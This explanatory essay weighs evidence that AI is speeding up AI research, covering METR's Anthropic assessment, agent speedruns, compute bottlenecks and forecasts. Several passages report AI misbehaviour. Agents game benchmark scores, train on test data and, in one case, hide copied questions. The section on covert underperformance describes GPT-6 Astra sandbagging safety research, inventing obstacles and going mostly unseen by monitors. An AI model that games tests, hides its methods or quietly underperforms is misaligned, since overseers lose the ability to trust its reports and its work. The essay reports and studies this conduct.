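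### Cheating on the score

Some of the agents used those unlimited submissions to cheat. An agent would change its answer to a single test question, resubmit, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a related task, where the model was supposed to judge whether computer programs were correct, agents simply ran the programs. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these exploits, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. They therefore recommend using entirely new data to test any method that agents discover. Their own best method passed this test on two other data sets.

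Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to check each agent's code and training data. In one batch of tests, it flagged 23 cases in which agents had trained on test questions or close copies of them. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs. It once renamed the functions in copied questions, apparently to hide where they came from. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. The researchers gave each flagged run the untrained model's score.

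The speedrun offers fewer opportunities to game the score, but agents found some. After seeing attempts to cheat in early versions of its test, METR moved the clock and the loss calculation into files that agents could not edit, and added a check that the model was untrained when the clock started. Agents still exploited the target itself. One froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target, and another stopped training at the first measurement that reached it. Both changes made the run faster within the rules, but the maintainer rejected them as too brittle to be useful. No program would have caught them, because the problem was that the agents had learned nothing about training models.

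Tighter rules seem to help. In Prime Intellect's August test, agents had to confirm each record with eight runs from fixed starting points. An AI monitor inspected every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

### How a record differs from a proof

The speedrun shares the features that made mathematics suitable for AI agents: a fixed goal, attempts that take few resources, and a quick check. But the check can only make it unlikely that an attempt passes by luck. On the students' machine, the loss typically varied by 0.0014 between runs of the same code, about twice the average improvement that earned them their record. Prime Intellect's agents had to reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, which left roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. An agent that makes thousands of attempts could still pass that way. A proof checker has no such error rate,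 so a proof that passes is just as trustworthy after ten thousand failed attempts.

A theorem also remains true whatever anyone proves later, but an improvement to a training method depends on the rest of the method. In the August test, Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced its previous record, because a new way of rescaling the updates had made them useless. Changes that fail can also work later, once the rest of the method is different. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting that it had already finished tuning under an older version of the method.

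What matters most to a laboratory is whether results from small models hold in large ones, and the evidence is mixed. Muon worked on a model with 124 million parameters and was later used in some of the largest open models. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it raised the score by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied the idea badly, and they tried only one way of extracting the signal it needs. A laboratory has to repeat an experiment at the scale where it wants to use the result, whereas a mathematician can use a proven lemma in a longer proof without checking it again.

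## Anthropic and OpenAI: how much AI already speeds up AI research

The speedrun is one small problem, isolated from the rest of AI research. Patel opens his essay with evidence from inside the companies that build the largest models, where he says AI is "already dramatically speeding up further AI progress". He cites three findings from September to November 2026: METR's assessment of Anthropic, Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI's figures on how much its researchers use coding agents. Of these, only METR's assessment measures how fast the models are improving.

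### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about the hours of two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the information it received, which includes figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

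METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. These are the tasks used to test the models, not the research that Anthropic's staff do. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

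The public part of the calculation uses scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of data and method:

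| Data and method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

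Adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. A jump could come simply from training a larger model, which a laboratory can't do every few months, whereas a steeper slope suggests that the research is going faster.

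All these figures also depend on the assumption, which nobody can check directly, that a point on the index represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that was not already public. It let METR share its main conclusions freely, but removed "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose when a finding depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

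METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further over the next year, but, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis is especially relevant to Patel's forecast. Without it, readers have to rely on METR's judgement, whereas anyone can download OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and run the check. Even the full report would probably not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to put it together.

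The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) sets out the two conditions for crossing it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI, not more compute, is the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

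Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in the public version of its August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and said "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

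METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not observations of current models.

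### Twice as fast as when?

Patel says METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is "2x what it was a year ago". He leaves out the estimate's range, from 1.3 to 3, but keeps the restriction to well-scoped tasks, which some news reports dropped. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

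Patel also uses a different baseline from METR, which compares the recent pace with the average over the nineteen months up to October 2025. He compares it with the pace a year before his essay, in November 2025, when the faster trend had already begun. The pace may hardly have changed since then.

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled once, around October 2025, and then stayed the same, the company will make two years of progress at the old pace every year. If the pace doubles every year, total progress will soon be enormous. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, which a single change of slope can't show.

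### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. The main public reason for this guess is that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also thinks other factors influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

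Ruling out compute still leaves other explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the leading scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, since agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

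This explanation is hard to dismiss on the public evidence. If agents had doubled the pace of research, OpenAI's capability scores should have sped up a second time in 2026, because its researchers also use agents heavily. OpenAI's pretraining loss did fall much faster that year, but its scores showed no matching acceleration. METR's account also requires that something other than AI steepened Anthropic's trend in late 2025, then faded as AI came to account for most of the steepness. That could have happened, and METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning, which are not public but should help to tell the two explanations apart.

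METR's view deserves some extra weight because its staff did not expect the result. Mowshowitz reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had likewise expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that faster progress supports the idea of a feedback loop whatever caused it. If AI did not cause the acceleration, research effort must be yielding more progress than before, which would also strengthen the loop. But how long the acceleration lasts depends heavily on its cause. A gain from reinforcement learning could run out once laboratories have made the easy improvements, while AI's contribution to research should grow with each better model.

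### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that the public track how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Patel cites the figure from the first measure: Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

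According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic measures Claude's role in its research on a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of self-driving cars. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. AI leads at AL4, where it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, so people and Claude did most of it together without Claude in the lead.

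To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

Anthropic's own model thus both gathered the evidence and judged it. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, such as missing how much a person contributed. Written records make this mistake more likely, because a Slack message asking Claude to run an experiment doesn't show the week the sender spent choosing it. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise since February.

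That rise is steep partly because of how Anthropic counts. A task adds nothing to the total until Claude does enough of it to lead, and then it counts in full. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the curve and finds Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of them were, but Anthropic presumably handed over the easiest ones first.

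### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

Patel reports that the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values this use at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, so the company's real costs may be much lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November.

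At the $150 an hour that METR used for speedrun contestants, a person costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. A heavy user's agents in August therefore cost about as much as six people, but they didn't necessarily do the work of six. Researchers don't personally pay for the agents, and many agents may repeat one another's work or follow up ideas that nobody would have paid a person to try.

OpenAI's September 2026 post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with the company's figures. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, divides the evidence into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include agent use, and the outputs include lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the capability index, which is the closest equivalent to METR's measure.

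The September post also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the November post, however, Udinmwen reports that agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. The two posts are compatible if the intern succeeds at long tasks mainly when a person steers it, and the time that person spends offsets some of the time saved.

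### Share of work, output per researcher, pace of progress

It is tempting to treat these findings as three measurements of the same speed-up, but AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. The standard way to calculate the effect is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster. If AI makes a share p of the work go s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is:

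1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With Claude's 26% as p, this gives:

| How fast Claude does its share | Speed-up of the whole |
| --- | --- |
| Twice as fast | 1.15 times |
| Ten times as fast | 1.31 times |
| In no time at all | 1.35 times |

Even in the last case, the remaining 74% still has to be done, so the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The work that Claude leads therefore can't by itself explain a doubling of the pace.

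Claude's help with the rest of the work could make up the difference. Suppose Claude's 26% takes no time, Claude makes another 64% of the work 1.5 times as fast by collaborating, and the last 10% is unchanged. The work as a whole then goes 1.9 times as fast, which happens to be METR's figure. So Anthropic's and METR's numbers are compatible, but only if modest help with ordinary work matters more than the 26% that gets the attention.

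Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers do the same work as before, only faster. In practice, when code becomes cheap they write more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as they had before 2025, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, estimates what the eightfold increase means for a researcher's total output. His simplest model is:

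U = M^β

U is the factor by which total output rises, M is the factor by which code output rises, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Under Amdahl's law, U could be at most 2, even if coding took no time.

The eightfold increase is some evidence against the stricter limit. If code were useful only in a fixed proportion to thinking, writing and discussion, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could never have used more than twice as much code. Kwa also finds that his result barely depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If it replaces other work badly, researchers must have moved much of their coding time to other work, so each remaining hour of coding must produce about 23 times as much code, and total output rises by a factor of 2.75. If it replaces other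 work very well, they now code nearly all day at about four times the old rate, and total output rises by a factor of 3.07.

All of this depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. By a rough estimate, developers in an early 2025 METR trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that would bring Kwa's estimate down to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa takes such things into account and settles on about 2.5. He gives little weight to self-reports. Anthropic's staff reported a median gain of four times in March 2026, but the developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

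A laboratory whose researchers produce 2.5 times as much won't progress 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, if compute stays the same. With 2.83 times the output, the pace is 1.77 times as fast, and with 2.5 times the output, it is about 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the output.

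| Step | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Code per engineer | 8 |
| Output per researcher | about 2.5 |
| Pace of progress | about 1.7 |

The factor gets smaller at each step, so Patel's more dramatic figures, which come from the early steps, are less informative than METR's.

The gap may since have widened. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports, based on a securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Under Kwa's simple model, this would mean nearly 7 times the output per researcher and nearly 3 times the pace, at the top of the range that METR considered plausible. The two counts of code may use different definitions, but the amount of code is probably growing much faster than its value.

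Some of the work that AI doesn't do may grow. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has found human code review is now its bottleneck, and eight times as much code means much more to review. Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". If so, its researchers would spend a growing share of their time on judgment, until AI can help with that too.

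### Poor work that looks like honest failure

A laboratory that hands research to AI agents also has to know whether they are trying. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on the tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

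The poor work tended to be on tasks the model had ethical doubts about. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. But the model didn't refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not found out why.

A model could also hold back in mathematics by giving up on a proof it could have finished, but any proof that passes the checker is valid regardless. In AI research, much of what agents report is that an idea they tried didn't help. The score looks the same whether the idea was bad or the agent tested it poorly. A laboratory can repeat the experiment with another agent or have a person review the work, but both use up some of the time and compute that the agents were supposed to save.

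## The frontier training run: when testing an idea is expensive

Checking a finished proof costs very little, even when it runs to 17 million lines. But to test an idea for a better AI model, someone has to train a model with it and measure the result. That can cost anywhere from a few dollars to many millions, depending on how large the model has to be for the result to be meaningful.

Suppose a laboratory has 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments. The costs below are for H100 GPUs, assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

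| Compute per test (FLOP) | Number of tests | Cost of each test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁹ | 10 million | about $17 |
| 10²¹ | 100,000 | about $1,700 |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | about $1.7 million |
| 10²⁶ | 1 | about $170 million |

If one idea in a thousand is good, ten million small tests will find about 10,000 good ideas, while a hundred large tests have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding one.

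Large tests are also slow. A test at 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 10,000 GPUs for nearly three days. With more GPUs the laboratory could run several at once, but then it couldn't use the result of one to design the next.

Labs therefore try most ideas on small models first, although these tests understate the benefit of changes like the transformer, which help more as compute grows. If AI agents supply almost unlimited ideas and analysis, the pace of research will depend on how much careful thought can make up for experiments that labs can't run.

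### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost will increase its compute per researcher by σ%.

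Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0 they are like taxis and drivers, where a second driver is no use without a second taxi. The formula above is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches K^γ × L^(1−γ).

With equal weights (γ = ½) and compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes 2L/(L + 1) for σ = 0.5 and √L for σ = 1. A hundred times the labour gives ten times the output at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.5 even unlimited labour can't more than double output.

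| Labour | Output at σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Laboratories could end up near the bottom of this table. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

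However, complements don't always impose a tight limit. With equal weights and fixed compute, unlimited labour can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. An elasticity slightly below 1 would therefore do little to weaken Patel's forecast of one very fast year.

Whitfill and Wu ask the more extreme question of whether growth could explode on fixed compute. In their model, better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if each advance makes the next advance of the same proportional size easier to find. But in that case human researchers alone would eventually have caused an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

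### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

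When Whitfill and Wu measure K as raw compute, they get an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily. When they measure K as the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models (its research compute divided by its training compute), the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is theoretically impossible, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

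The versions give different values of σ because a large experiment can become more expensive even as compute becomes cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a laboratory triples its compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by a larger factor than its price has fallen, so σ is about 1.6. Now suppose the largest models also need eight times as much compute. An experiment at that scale costs four times as much, and the laboratory can run only three eighths as many per researcher. The number of experiments per researcher has fallen by a smaller factor than their price has risen, so σ is about 0.7.

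The right figure depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two figures. They have better data for the first version, but if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate.

Neither estimate is solid. The first falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, which moves it from substitutes to borderline complements. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

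Whitfill and Wu later helped write a broader study, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), which calls the earlier findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which is very different from the one-to-three ratio Whitfill and Wu had used. A different ratio would affect σ only if it had changed over the years.

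Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories measure σ directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Until someone does this, most models of AI progress have to assume an answer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves them out of its model. The formula Kwa used to convert researchers' output into a pace of progress has an exponent of 0.55 and behaves like the case σ = 1, so it implies that more labour always helps, and by a predictable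 amount.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues start from rough estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. For efficiency to keep growing at this pace without more people or chips, each tripling would have to improve AI enough to triple research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point would have to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

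Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high, so the loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself. They also expect the loop to strengthen, because newer models add more to research per point than older ones did.

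Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues in his chart of the loop, but their figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. By their method, a gap as large as Naam's would mean that productivity had risen by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. That is plausible, since technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

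Naam also argues that keeping up today's pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. That is a reasonable reading of history, in which research effort had to triple every year to produce steady progress. But he saw no signs of acceleration when he wrote in late September, and less than six weeks later METR published its finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

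Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the version of the loop that needs no extra chips. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he describes a "software-only singularity" as a loop in which AIs use a fixed pool of compute ever more efficiently, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. He doesn't call this impossible, but thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence in it. Erdil earlier co-wrote a study of the returns to research. Whitfill and Wu rely on that study for the case in which labour easily replaces compute, but they describe its evidence as mixed.

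### Getting more from each experiment

Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a possible way around the limit. It has a factor, x, for how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test a thousandth the size of a full training run is just as informative, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many on the same chips, and x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't affect whether growth runs away. But if AIs kept getting better at extrapolating, x would keep rising, and so would the number of useful experiments those chips could run.

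Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can predict results at large scale. Researchers can already predict some of these results from very small models, and further research could improve the predictions. But small experiments may reveal little about what works as the largest models keep growing.

Laboratories could also look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they kept getting more compute. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small training runs, as academic groups already do. If this is right, past progress makes compute look more essential than it is.

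*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how AI chooses experiments. It tested 20 models on eight new research problems, such as selecting training text. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Each model and expert had 40 hours on one H100.

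The main measure is how much less compute a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 GPU-hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

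Jaffe and Sherburn also found some direct evidence that labour can replace compute. Making Opus 5.0 think more between experiments cut the compute it needed for the same results by a factor of about 1.4, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. The extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53%. METR's speedrun test is less encouraging, since the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

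Other results from *TasteVal* also suggest limits:

- The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are getting much faster at reaching an expert's result, but not at surpassing it.
- Unlike the best human experts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to find out whether a gain was just noise.
- When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure.
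- An AI judge found no genuinely new component in 540 final submissions.

All these experiments were small. A model had forty hours on an H100 for each problem, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a training run at 10²⁶ FLOP uses over a million times as much compute. The study therefore shows that AIs can choose small experiments well, but not that they can tell which results will hold in a large model.

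### More chips

Compute won't stay fixed. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to Dwarkesh Patel, told Dwarkesh that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that total compute doubles every six months. In the paper, the pace of progress rises only with the square root of research compute, so it doubles every year even if AI models become no better at research. If compute doubled every nine months instead, the pace would rise by about 60% a year.

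More chips help less if the largest models grow just as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A company following both trends would be able to run fewer full-scale experiments each year. It could run more by keeping its models smaller, but it would give up some of the progress that comes from size.

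Agents also use chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Laboratories don't publish how they divide compute between agents and experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much has shifted from experiments to agents.

### Six years of progress in one year

Patel expects as much progress in a single year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6. That would probably require research to speed up more than sixfold, because laboratories also trained the later models with far more compute.

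At four to five times as much training compute a year, six years bring a 4,000- to 16,000-fold increase. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, they add a factor of 729. A laboratory with only one year gets the usual four- or fivefold increase in compute, and better methods have to supply the rest:

| Growth in training compute | Gain needed from better methods in one year | Years this would take at the usual pace |
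| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times a year | about 750,000 times | 12.3 |
| 5 times a year | about 2.3 million times | 13.3 |

Research would therefore have to go 12 or 13 times as fast as usual. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate of past progress, in which efficiency grows tenfold each year once improvements after pretraining are included. At that rate, research would have to go only about nine times as fast. Both calculations treat better methods and more compute as interchangeable, which is doubtful if the value of the best methods can only be seen in large training runs. Patel's claim is also about what the models can do, not the amount of compute they are equivalent to, so the figures only roughly approximate it.

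In the earlier example with equal weights and fixed compute, unlimited labour can increase output twelvefold only if σ is at least about 0.78. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is above that, and their second is far below it.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress might accelerate if compute and data were not constraints. They use estimates of the returns to research, which compare the growth of research effort with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the returns are above 1, full automation makes progress accelerate. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, though for two of them the uncertainty range extends below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on the extra chips.

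On average, these estimates imply that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half, which is roughly the speed Patel needs, but it doesn't get there in the first year. The first three doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, so there are fewer than four in the year after full automation, compared with 2.7 at a constant pace.

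Most of the acceleration comes in the second year, and after about 19 months the formula gives infinite progress, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues warn that such models break down in the limit, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. So even these favourable assumptions don't support a compressed first year, and they support a compressed second year only where the model is least reliable.

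As Ord pointed out, each round of the loop also takes time. A large training run can last three months or more, so at most four such runs can be done in sequence in a year. Laboratories could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model after pretraining, or by training each new model faster with more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach would help.

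### Forecasts for the next few years

The forecasts below are hard to compare exactly because they concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Within a year, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 |
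| Jack Clark | By the end of 2028, AI able to build its own successor without help | 60% |

The first two forecasts come from the debate Patel published on 27 November 2026. Erdil said "10-20%", which Patel rounded to about 20%. Kokotajlo is an author at the AI Futures Project. Christiano's forecast, which assumes nobody slows development down, appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Cunningham and colleagues report the May forecast by Clark, who works at Anthropic.

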